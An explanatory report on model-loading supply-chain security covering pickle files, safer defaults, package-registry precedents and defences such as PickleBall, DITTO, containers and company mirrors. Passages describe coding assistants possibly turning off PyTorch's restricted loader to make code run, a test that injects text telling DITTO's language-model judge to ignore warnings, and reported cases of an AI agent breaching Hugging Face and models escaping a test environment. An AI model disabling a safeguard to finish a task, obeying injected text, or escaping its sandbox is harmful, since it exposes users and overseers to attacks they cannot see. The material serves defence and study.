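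Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a flaw later found in the new default, weights-only loading. In PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory during loading, which might let an attacker run code. The default still helped, because such an attack is usually much harder to build than a pickle that names `os.system`, but only up-to-date installations had the fix.

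### Loading code written by AI assistants

AI coding assistants also write loading calls, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often those calls are unsafe. An assistant trained on code older than PyTorch 2.6 may leave out `weights_only`, which is now the safe choice. But when a load fails, the first suggestion in the error message is `weights_only=False`, and an assistant may apply that fix because public code contains many examples of it.

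A researcher could test this by giving an assistant a program that fails because the restricted loader has rejected a file. The assistant might turn off the restriction, allow the blocked function, or stop and ask where the file came from. Repeating the test with a malicious file would show whether the assistant considers the blocked function's name. The results would probably also depend on the instructions, since a request to "make this work" encourages the quickest fix.

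### How much the defaults changed

For users of up-to-date libraries, the PyTorch change probably did more than any label. Excluding the 79.6 million monthly downloads from repositories with a rejected model, up to about 320 million downloads from pickle-only repositories could go through the restricted loader without anyone having to act. The true number is lower because some users have old versions of PyTorch, some libraries pass `weights_only=False`, Kellas and colleagues tested only the more popular repositories, and not every download leads to a load.

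The transformers library's default of loading safetensors when available may have reached even more people, since repositories with both formats had about four times as many downloads as pickle-only ones. This default gives users no error to override, but it has no effect when a publisher offers only pickle.

Removing dataset scripts is the strictest of the three changes. Once someone upgrades, the library no longer runs a stranger's script, even if the publisher or user wants it to. But the people most attached to scripts can stay on an old version.

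Each change also left some unsafe loading in place or moved it elsewhere. With PyTorch, much of the decision about whether to load models safely passed from users to the maintainers of libraries such as flair and Ultralytics. This could be an improvement, because maintainers know which functions their library's models need and could add only those to the allowlist. Ultralytics has written such a list but doesn't use it by default. When maintainers turn the restriction off instead, the risk is harder to notice than before, because users may assume that PyTorch's new default protects them.

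Weights-only loading can also increase the need for custom code. People who used to restore a whole model from one file now need its definition separately. If that definition is only in the publisher's repository, they may turn on the remote code flag, which PyTorch's loading restrictions don't affect.

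## What package registries learned about alerts and defaults

Software packages are the closest precedent for shared models, and researchers have studied how developers use packages for much longer. Most programs rely on packages of code, called dependencies, that strangers publish in registries such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. Registries and toolmakers have tried alerts, signatures, stricter logins and safer defaults, with very different results.

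### Update proposals

GitHub's Dependabot can alert a project's maintainers to a known flaw in a dependency or open a pull request that installs the repaired version (a security update). It can also open a pull request whenever a new version of a dependency comes out, even if the old one had no flaw (a version update).

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin, which found that projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without notification tools. But developers merged only about a third of the pull requests. In a survey, they mainly worried that an update would break something, that they couldn't tell what it would change, and that adapting their own code would take too much work.

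*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 known flaws in Maven packages to the projects that used them. It found 1,677 cases in which a project installed the fixed version. In 85.3% of these, the project updated only after the flaw appeared in NVD, a median of 88 days later. A fixed version was usually available before the flaw became public, so a lack of fixes doesn't explain most of the delay.

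News of the flaw seems to have prompted few of the updates. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 pull requests and issues linked to the updates, and only 12 mentioned the flaw. Some developers may have acted on a warning without mentioning it. But in the two most common sequences of events, the first pull request or issue was opened a median of 58 or 105 days after disclosure, and the update followed within about a week.

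The delay varied with how the project used Dependabot at the time:

| Dependabot feature in use | Cases | Median delay after the repaired version came out | Cases more than 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

Version updates had by far the shortest delay, although they are routine proposals and not warnings. Dependabot proposes them as soon as a new version exists, but it can't propose a security update until someone publishes the flaw. However, maintainers who set up version updates may be more diligent in other ways, so the feature may not explain the whole difference.

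The figures also cover only cases in which a project updated. These 1,677 cases are 3.8% of the 44,450 pairings of a flaw with an exposed project, and Hasan and colleagues observed no update in the rest. They couldn't see Dependabot's alerts either, so they can't tell how many developers received one and ignored it.

### Alerts about code that never runs

A dependency scanner compares a project's package versions with a list of versions with known flaws, but it usually doesn't check whether the project uses the faulty part of the package. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) inspected 113 alerts by hand in 16 repositories, each with fewer than 20 alerts. They confirmed nine, and the other 92% were false. In one Ruby project, ten alerts concerned the large library activesupport. Nearly all described attacks over the web, but the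 project used a small, separate part of the library and never loaded the faulty modules.

Larger studies report lower shares of irrelevant alerts, partly because they count an alert as irrelevant only if no chain of function calls leads from the program to the faulty code. *CAPE* (2026) found that 43.3% of 6,138 reported flaws in 30 projects were irrelevant by that test. The average was 53.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 27.4% for Python projects, because JavaScript projects install many tools that developers use only while building the program.

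*From Noise to Signal* (Pu, Ying and Gu, 2026) traced 27 flaws through all of npm, more than 34 million package versions, and found that 68.28% of the apparent effects on other packages were irrelevant. For six major flaws, nearly a quarter of the packages that listed the flawed package as a direct dependency never imported any code from it.

Toolmakers have tried to reduce the number of alerts. GitHub expected to remove about 15% of npm alerts with one feature that automatically dismisses false alarms, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025). Zhou and colleagues cut their 113 alerts to 42, keeping all nine real ones, by checking whether each program used the faulty functions.

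Such filters can also hide real problems. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) points out that maps of function calls are incomplete, especially in Python, where programs often choose which function to call while running. A developer who reads "not reachable" will stop looking, so a wrong verdict can leave a flaw unfixed.

In Zhou and colleagues' sample, about 1 in 13 alerts was real. When Ali and Case pooled the flags of four model scanners, about 1 in 71 was real. The two samples cover different dangers, but they suggest that developers have even less reason to trust warnings on model hubs than those on package registries.

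### Waiting before an update

Updating quickly can also expose a project to an attack. In March 2026, someone used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of the JavaScript package axios. These versions installed a program for controlling the victim's computer. A project that accepted every new release immediately could have installed one of them.

In July 2025, Dependabot gained a cooldown setting, which holds back new versions for a chosen number of days so that others have time to find malware. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that used Dependabot. In the first ten months, 135 (9.2%) turned cooldown on, and none abandoned it completely. Most of these used a single delay for all updates, usually seven days.

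The researchers also read the commit messages and discussions behind each decision. In 75 cases the reason was purely security, and 43 of those decisions followed a warning about the missing delay from a linter, a program that checks files for mistakes. Like the encryption library's warnings, these identify a definite problem with a quick fix. But Tanaka and colleagues didn't count the developers who saw the same warning and did nothing.

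GitHub made a delay the default in July 2026, according to an announcement that Tanaka and colleagues cite. The delay should now apply to many of the repositories that never turned it on.

### Signatures

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examines why some publishers sign their work and others don't. It compares Maven Central, PyPI, Hugging Face and Docker Hub, which distributes programs bundled with everything they need to run. The study is a quasi-experiment, meaning that it compares groups under different rules without randomly assigning anyone to them.

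For each registry, the researchers took packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. The table gives the results for 2023:

| Registry | Position on signing | Files or commits signed | Valid signatures among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Played down from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
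| Hugging Face | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and only 296 of those signatures were valid.

Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that a registry's policy determines how many publishers sign, and its tools determine whether they sign correctly. Docker Hub's tool checks each signature as the publisher makes it, so none were invalid, but hardly anyone used it. Maven requires signatures, so nearly everyone signed, but more than a quarter of the signatures failed the researchers' checks, mostly because the key had expired or the researchers couldn't find it.

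Changes over time also suggest policy matters. The signing rate on PyPI fell after the registry removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing in March 2018. Docker Hub's rate rose in early 2020, a few months after the site began to show more about each image's origin. Schorlemmer and colleagues tested the six months around each event and found both changes statistically significant. But the same test found a small, significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's decision, even though that decision is unlikely to have affected people who publish on Docker Hub. The gap between Maven and the others is therefore stronger evidence than any of these tests.

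Attacks had no visible effect on signing. In April 2019, a break-in at Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there didn't rise noticeably until the following year. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020 led to new US government rules on software security, but signing didn't change noticeably at any of the registries.

Publishers who had signed once usually kept signing. On Docker Hub, 2.47% of all images had a signature, compared with 88.30% of images from publishers who had already signed an earlier version. The effort of starting may be the main obstacle, as Schorlemmer and colleagues argue, but people who sign once may also care more about security.

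The comparison assumes that people use the four registries in similar ways. Schorlemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true of Hugging Face, where many publishers are researchers with little reason to follow secure engineering practices. None of their main conclusions depend on the assumption being true of Hugging Face.

Signing also solves only part of the problem. An attacker can sign a malicious model from his own account, and the signature will be valid. On Hugging Face, a signature covers one commit, so a model can include both signed and unsigned changes.

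### Two-factor login

Two-factor login requires proof of identity besides a password, which makes a publisher's account harder to take over. The protection depends on how the registry delivers that proof. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) explains that npm sends it by email by default. If a maintainer's address uses an abandoned domain, an attacker can register the domain and receive the email.

npm also let publishers create access tokens that skip the second step, mainly useful for programs that publish new versions automatically. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets out a plan to close this gap. From August 2026, such tokens were to lose the power to change passwords, package maintainers and other account settings. Around January 2027, they will also stop publishing packages directly. A person will have to approve each release with a second factor,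 or the publisher will have to use a system that doesn't rely on a long-lived token.

A compulsory login step reaches publishers who would never have chosen it. It is less clear whether it has reduced account takeovers, since there seem to be no published counts from before and after. The requirement is also hard to apply to automated systems, which can't answer a login prompt. npm let them use tokens that skip the step, so anyone who stole a token could skip it too. Some developers leave the remote code flag on for their servers because those can't answer a prompt either.

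### Install scripts

Until July 2026, installing an npm package could run code before the developer had used the package. Publishers could include scripts that npm ran automatically during installation with all the user's privileges, as *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) describes. Some packages use these install scripts to compile code for the user's machine. Two recent attack campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, also relied on them, according to Daily Security Review's *npm v12 Disables Auto-Run Scripts to Cut Supply Chain Risk*.

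Users could already turn the scripts off, but they had to know about the setting. Version 12 of npm reversed the default, so scripts run only if the developer has approved them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains how to prepare for the upgrade. Version 11.16 shows warnings but still runs the scripts. The developer enters a command that lists the packages with scripts, then approves or rejects them, and npm saves the approvals in `package.json`, the file that lists a project's dependencies.

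Package install scripts are the closest parallel to custom code in a model, because in both cases a stranger's code runs when the user is only trying to obtain something. They differ mainly in how the user gives permission. An npm approval names a package and sits in a file that colleagues can review. The remote code flag is often a single argument in a loading call, and if the program lets users choose the model, the flag allows code from any model they choose.

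Scripts are rare, since only 2.2% of npm packages have them. But the average package relies on 79 others, directly or indirectly. If scripts were spread evenly, the chance that at least one of the 79 has a script would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^{79} \approx 83\%$$

The true figure may differ a lot, because a few popular packages make up much of what people install. Still, many npm projects will probably have something to approve, and some developers may approve everything to get their program working. Model users usually load one model at a time, and few models have custom code, so the same default should interrupt them far less often.

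There are no figures yet on which packages developers have allowed to run scripts. They should be fairly easy to collect, because many projects publish their `package.json` on GitHub. Researchers could compare the number of packages each project allows with the number of its dependencies that have scripts.

The new default also covers only installation. A malicious package can still act when the developer's program imports it.

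### Office macros

Macros are small programs inside Microsoft Office documents. Criminals used to email documents with malicious macros and persuade recipients to enable them with one click on a bar above the document, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced by Petri. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking VBA macros, a common type, in files from the internet. Users now see a message that Microsoft has blocked the macros, with a button to learn more, as Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* shows. To run the macros, they have to remove a mark that Windows puts on downloaded files.

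Microsoft temporarily withdrew the change because of the trouble it caused. Binary Defense reported that some users couldn't find the setting that removes the mark, and that some administrators thought the change would burden people who had to unblock files many times a day. Microsoft resumed blocking macros on 27 July 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*.

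*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that attacks with macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Microsoft had announced in October 2021 that it would block an older type, XL4 macros. Over the same period, campaigns that used shortcut files or containers such as ISO and RAR files rose by nearly 175%. Attackers favored containers partly because the mark Windows puts on downloads stayed on the container, so a document extracted from it looked like a local file.

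Most of this shift happened before the final rollout, so attackers seem to have been reacting to Microsoft's announcements as well as to the blocking itself. Monthly figures depended heavily on a few large groups, one of which caused a spike in March 2022. But the decline lasted, according to Cybersecurity Dive: Proofpoint counted almost 700 campaigns with VBA macros in 2021, and by 2023 macros barely appeared in the data. A second security company saw a similar change. Wixey, in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, reports fewer detections of common Office formats and more attacks that used archives and disk images.

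These figures count attempted attacks, so they don't show whether fewer people became victims. The rise in containers and shortcuts also can't be subtracted from the fall in macros, because the two percentages start from different totals. But the new routes seem to have been less dependable for criminals. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that attackers had to keep changing their methods and that no single technique had replaced macros. Model hubs can expect something similar. As libraries restrict pickle files, attackers have more reason to use custom code and chat templates, and some already do.

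### How models differ from packages

Developers can usually resolve a dependency alert by installing the repaired version. A malicious model has no repaired version, and a user who wants to avoid even a harmless pickle needs someone to convert it to safetensors. The closest equivalent to a Dependabot pull request is the one the safetensors converter opens, which most owners leave unmerged.

Updating quickly is also less clearly a good idea for custom code than for packages, where a newer version often removes a known flaw. Pinning a version of custom code is safer. A delay like Dependabot's might suit people who want new versions. A seven-day wait would have avoided both the credential-stealing models of November 2026 and the remote-control model that ModelShield found, because Hugging Face acted on each within days of its upload. But waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware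 in that time, and many people want to try a new model on the day it comes out.

Package alerts are often irrelevant because the program never calls the faulty function, and call tracing can filter out many of them. It would do little for models, because the suspicious function in a pickle normally runs when the file is opened without restriction, so the question is whether it does any harm. Model updates are also harder to review line by line than package updates, since two versions may differ in billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. However, the code that runs during loading is usually short, so developers should still review changes to it.

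Dependabot also needs a file that lists a project's dependencies, and Yasmin and colleagues found that such files often omit models. Even ordinary Python packages can be hard to track. Zhou and colleagues looked at gym, a widely used Python library from OpenAI, whose requirements file listed 15 packages. Two scanning tools found only five of them because the file gave version ranges for the others. After the researchers produced a lock file, which records the exact version of everything a project installs, both tools found 32 packages. Neither file would list a model named in a line of Python code.

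Many model users are researchers who run an experiment once. They may have no project file to record an approval in and nobody to review a pull request. A safe default in the loading library still protects them if their version is recent, and so does a rule that publishers must meet before they upload. Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no sign that compulsory signing had made Maven less popular. But Maven has required signing since 2005, and a hub that introduced a rule now would already hold millions of models that predate it, including many of the old pickle files that people still download.

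## Protections that do not rely on the user's attention

Even if hubs required safer formats for new uploads, people would keep loading old pickle files, some of which need functions that weights-only loading blocks. Kellas and colleagues built a loader called PickleBall that opens many of these files while restricting what they can do. Other measures check a file before anyone loads it, confine the code that runs during loading, or keep risky files away from users. Each has drawbacks, but none depends on the user noticing a warning.

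### An allowlist for each library

PyTorch's restricted loader starts with the same allowlist for every model. PickleBall makes a separate list for each kind of model, using the source code of the library that the model belongs to:

1. The user or the library's maintainer names the class of model to load, such as flair's `SequenceTagger`.
2. PickleBall reads the definition of that class and finds the types of its attributes, then the types of their attributes, until it finds nothing new.
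3. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that the method returns to two lists, one of things a file may import and one of functions it may call. Any other class goes only on the import list.
4. When someone loads a model, PickleBall takes the place of Python's pickle interpreter and enforces both lists.

The call list is much shorter. For YOLOv11, PickleBall allows 1,816 imports but only 61 calls.

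If a file calls a function that isn't on the list of allowed calls, PickleBall raises an error. If the file only imports something unexpected, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something later uses it. Publishers often leave details of the training run in a model file, and 12 flair models with such details still loaded because nothing used them.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. They counted a load as successful only if the model then gave the same result on a test input as it did when loaded without restrictions.

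| Library | Models tested | Loaded by PickleBall | Loaded by PyTorch's weights-only loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text analysis) | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 15 | 0 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| **All** | **252** | **201 (79.8%)** | **157 (62.3%)** |

YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Many of these files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. For example, a file may use `models.common.Conv` where PickleBall's list has `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. Without the two YOLO libraries, the success rate would be 96.3%. A list of alternative names might fix many of the failures, but for now PickleBall works least well on models whose own library turns off PyTorch's protection.

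PickleBall also stopped all 84 malicious files in the test. One was probably harmless, since Qin and colleagues found no malicious code in it and neither did Ali and Case. The others called functions such as `os.system`, which models don't need. An attacker who knew which functions PickleBall permits would have to build an attack from those. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but don't rule one out.

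Loading took 2.62% longer on average. The baseline was a pickle interpreter written in Python, which is slower than the C version Python normally uses, so the relative slowdown could be larger in practice. But the median delay was 0.42 milliseconds, and few users would notice even a much larger one.

Library maintainers would do most of the work. Generating the lists takes a median of 14 seconds, but Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis tool could process it. If maintainers published the lists with each release, users wouldn't have to do anything. This could suit flair, whose maintainers turned off weights-only loading.

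### Judging what a pickle does with a function

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, can allow a function in one file and flag it in another. It carries out a pickle's routine instructions, such as creating a list. When an instruction would import a function that isn't on PyTorch's allowlist, call that function, or use it to change an object, DITTO instead records a placeholder noting the operation and its inputs.

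DITTO then works backwards from each risky operation and keeps only the steps that led to it. This cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. For one malicious model, it cut 258 steps to two, which showed the file passing its own text to `eval`. DITTO gives the remaining steps to a language model and tells it that a harmless file should only rebuild the model's structure and weights. The language model explains how the file uses each risky function and gives a verdict. In a YOLO file, it correctly classified the use of `getattr` as harmless.

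Trimming the record also makes the verdicts more accurate. When Qin and colleagues gave the language model all of it, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

On the researchers' benchmark, DITTO's false negative rate was 0% and its false positive rate was 0.7%. It took 4.2 seconds per file, and the language model's analysis accounted for nearly all of that time. At that speed, one copy could check about 20,000 files a day.

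A perfect score on 92 malicious files leaves room for some misses. If future attacks resembled the benchmark, the true miss rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/92} \approx 3.2\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. But attackers choose their files, and they can design them to fool DITTO. Its code is public, so they can also test a file before uploading it.

An attacker could try to influence the language model directly. Qin and colleagues tested this by hiding a harmful command among more than 800 harmless steps and adding text that told the model the operations were standard and to ignore warnings. DITTO still caught the attack, but Qin and colleagues call their tests preliminary and accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

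The choice of language model matters too. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, although these were obvious demonstrations that did things like print a message. An attacker might also pad a file until its record is too long for the language model to read. The longest record in the benchmark was already about 196,000 tokens after trimming. A system that relies on DITTO should therefore block any file that DITTO can't finish checking.

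DITTO only produces a report. To protect someone who doesn't read reports, a hub or company has to block files based on DITTO's verdict.

### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage when harmful code does run. A common method is a container, which gives a program its own view of the computer's files and network. The following command uses Docker, a program for running containers, to start a model without network access:

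```
docker run --rm --network none --gpus all \
  -v /srv/models/chosen-model:/model:ro \
  -v /srv/results:/results \
  model-runner python summarise.py
```

The container can read the model's folder but can't change it, and the only other folder it shares with the host is the one for results. The command doesn't pass in any passwords or access keys. The model must already be on the disk, so a separate program has to download it first, without running any of its code.

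Sandboxing works for both pickles and custom code, and it doesn't depend on the loading library's own checks. It would have limited the harm from the flaws Mascellino reported in diffusers, which let a repository run code despite the library's safeguard. It doesn't stop malicious code from giving false results or reading the data the model is meant to process.

Containers share the host's operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is usually a stronger barrier. Stored credentials also matter, because an attacker can use them to reach other systems. In Hugging Face's July 2026 breach, according to Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, a malicious dataset ran code on a data-processing worker. The AI agent behind the attack then took control of the underlying machine, collected cloud credentials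 and moved through several internal clusters.

Shared folders can also weaken isolation. If a container shares a writable cache with the host, unwanted code written there, such as the files described in CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), remains after the container is deleted.

GPUs make isolation harder. A container that uses one needs access to the host's graphics driver, which runs with high privileges, so a flaw in the driver can let malicious code escape the container. A virtual machine usually needs all or part of a GPU reserved for it, which leaves less capacity for everyone else on a team that shares only a few.

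For pickle files, teams can often avoid this problem by converting the weights to safetensors in an isolated environment without a GPU, then loading the result normally. Custom code has to run every time someone uses the model, so it needs isolation each time.

A company could also run a model in isolation to see whether it does anything harmful, but a test that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is safe. Ali and Case's ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 files labelled malicious in the PickleBall collection. Of those 37, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (16 only printed a message), four needed Windows, and five needed packages that weren't installed. Attackers could use similar conditions to keep their code inactive during a test.

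Siddiq and colleagues recommend that platforms run untrusted custom code in a sandbox by default. Some managed hosting services already restrict such code, and developers complain in online discussions that they can't deploy their models there.

### Company mirrors

A company mirror is an internal copy of selected models. If the company also blocks direct downloads from public hubs, its developers can load only what the mirror's administrators have admitted. Ant Group's internal copy of Hugging Face is one example.

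A mirror can accept only safetensors weights, pin each model to one commit, hold back Python files until someone has read them, and limit which publishers it copies from. HiddenLayer found that the malware in the fake OpenAI release of May 2026 came through a script called `loader.py`. Users launched the script themselves, so neither weights-only loading nor the remote code flag would have protected them. A mirror that copied only weights and settings would have left the script out.

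Restricting file formats is less useful against the five malicious GGUF models of November 2026, because the attack was in the chat template of an otherwise ordinary file. Typing "What is" was enough to trigger it in three of the models, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A mirror that accepts GGUF files would have to inspect their templates or replace them with its own.

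Pinning would have helped with the other two models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) dates their upload to 22 and 24 November, before the publisher added the instructions that launched the hidden program. A mirror that had copied the first version would have stored the program without the instructions to run it.

The company pays for the reviewers' time, and its developers have to wait for approval. If that takes too long, some will find a way around it. Siddiq and colleagues found some developers working around the remote code flag. A developer whose mirror leaves out a model's Python files could paste the code into the team's own project, where it would run without the flag and without the mirror's administrators knowing.

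A mirror also needs protection, because many machines trust what it supplies. According to Vectra AI, in the events that led to Hugging Face's breach, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw in a package proxy, a go-between server like a mirror.

### What a hub could enforce

A hub can protect users who have no mirror and don't know about isolation. After its breach, Hugging Face wrote that defending an online platform now means treating its data and models "as a first-class attack surface".

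The hub could refuse downloads of files marked "unsafe". This would have blocked the six malicious models that Hugging Face had flagged but left online, but also the 21 harmless files that Qin and colleagues found with that label in popular repositories.

A more accurate scanner wouldn't remove the need for human review. At DITTO's false positive rate of 0.7%, a scan of the 9,544 pickle files in those repositories would wrongly flag about 67. The actual number may be lower, because the benchmark included all 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly marked "unsafe". The hub's staff could inspect this many files before blocking any, although new uploads would keep adding to the work.

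The hub could also require safetensors for popular models. The 157 models in the PickleBall test that PyTorch's weights-only loader accepted should be the easiest to convert, since they contain little besides weights. They include all 76 from sentence_transformers, a library that represents the meaning of texts as numbers. Those 76 models had 204 million downloads in March 2025. Flair and YOLO models would be harder to convert because their files contain other objects, so their libraries would first need a new way to save them.

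Publishers would have to check the converted models, and older programs that expect pickle files would stop working. Hugging Face could introduce the rule in stages, as it did when it phased out dataset scripts, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*.

Banning custom model code would do more harm than banning dataset scripts, because a dataset can usually be stored as plain data but a new architecture needs code. Researchers would have to wait for a library to add their design before others could easily try it. Manual review, as on OpenMMLab, would be less drastic but hard to keep up with on Hugging Face, which was gaining thousands of repositories with custom code a month in 2025. Reviewers could start with repositories that pass a certain number of downloads, though the earliest users would still be unprotected.

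Blocking malicious files could also hurt security research. Kellas and colleagues took 82 of their 84 malicious files from earlier studies, which had found them on Hugging Face. Instead of blocking such files, the hub could move them to an archive that researchers have to apply to use.

A hub's rules also don't apply outside its own website. Hugging Face disabled the five malicious GGUF repositories, but Faisal reported that a copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models.

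### A team that needs custom code

Suppose a team at an insurance company wants to summarise claim letters with a new language model. Transformers doesn't include the architecture yet, so the model's repository has Python files alongside its safetensors weights, and the team's script turns on the remote code flag. The script runs in a container on a company server, and the container's environment variables include a database password and a cloud access key.

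The team is invented. Suppose the Python files contain the credential-stealing code that JFrog found in November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup, that code collected the container's environment variables and looked for an access token for Kubernetes, which manages containers. It sent what it found to Hugging Face, using a write token included in the code.

| Measure | Likely result for the team |
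|---|---|
| Weights-only loading, PickleBall or DITTO | No effect, because the malicious code isn't in a pickle |
| Hub requires safetensors | No effect, because the weights already comply |
| Hub refuses flagged downloads | Probably no effect, since Hugging Face showed no warning for the attacker's model without pickle files |
| Team pins a commit | Stops the attack only if the attacker added the code after that commit |
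| Mirror requires a review of Python files | Probably stops the attack before anyone loads the model |
| Ordinary container | No effect, because the password and key are inside it |
| Container without credentials | The code runs but finds no password or key to steal |
| Network access to Hugging Face only | No effect, because the stolen data goes to Hugging Face |
| The same access with uploads blocked | The code collects the credentials but can't upload them |
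| No network access | The code collects the credentials but can't send them anywhere |

A reviewer could easily have spotted the real attack because one of its files was called `modeling_evil.py`. A more careful attacker would choose an ordinary name and disguise the code. But custom code is usually short, and a developer reading it should question why code for a language model would need to read environment variables or upload a file.

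The team was already using a container, but this attack looked for the secrets that companies commonly put inside containers. Removing the password and key would be the most direct fix. If the summarising program needs the password to fetch the letters, a separate program could fetch them and leave them in a folder that the container can read.

ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking requests that add files to a repository. This is easier to introduce than blocking all network access and would have stopped this upload, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who found another permitted destination. Blocking all network access would stop that attacker too, but the team would have to download the model in advance and find another way to pass letters in and summaries out.

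If the team had to wait several weeks for a review or a new server, someone might try the model on a laptop instead. The malicious code would then run outside the company's server protections, on a machine that may hold the developer's own access keys.
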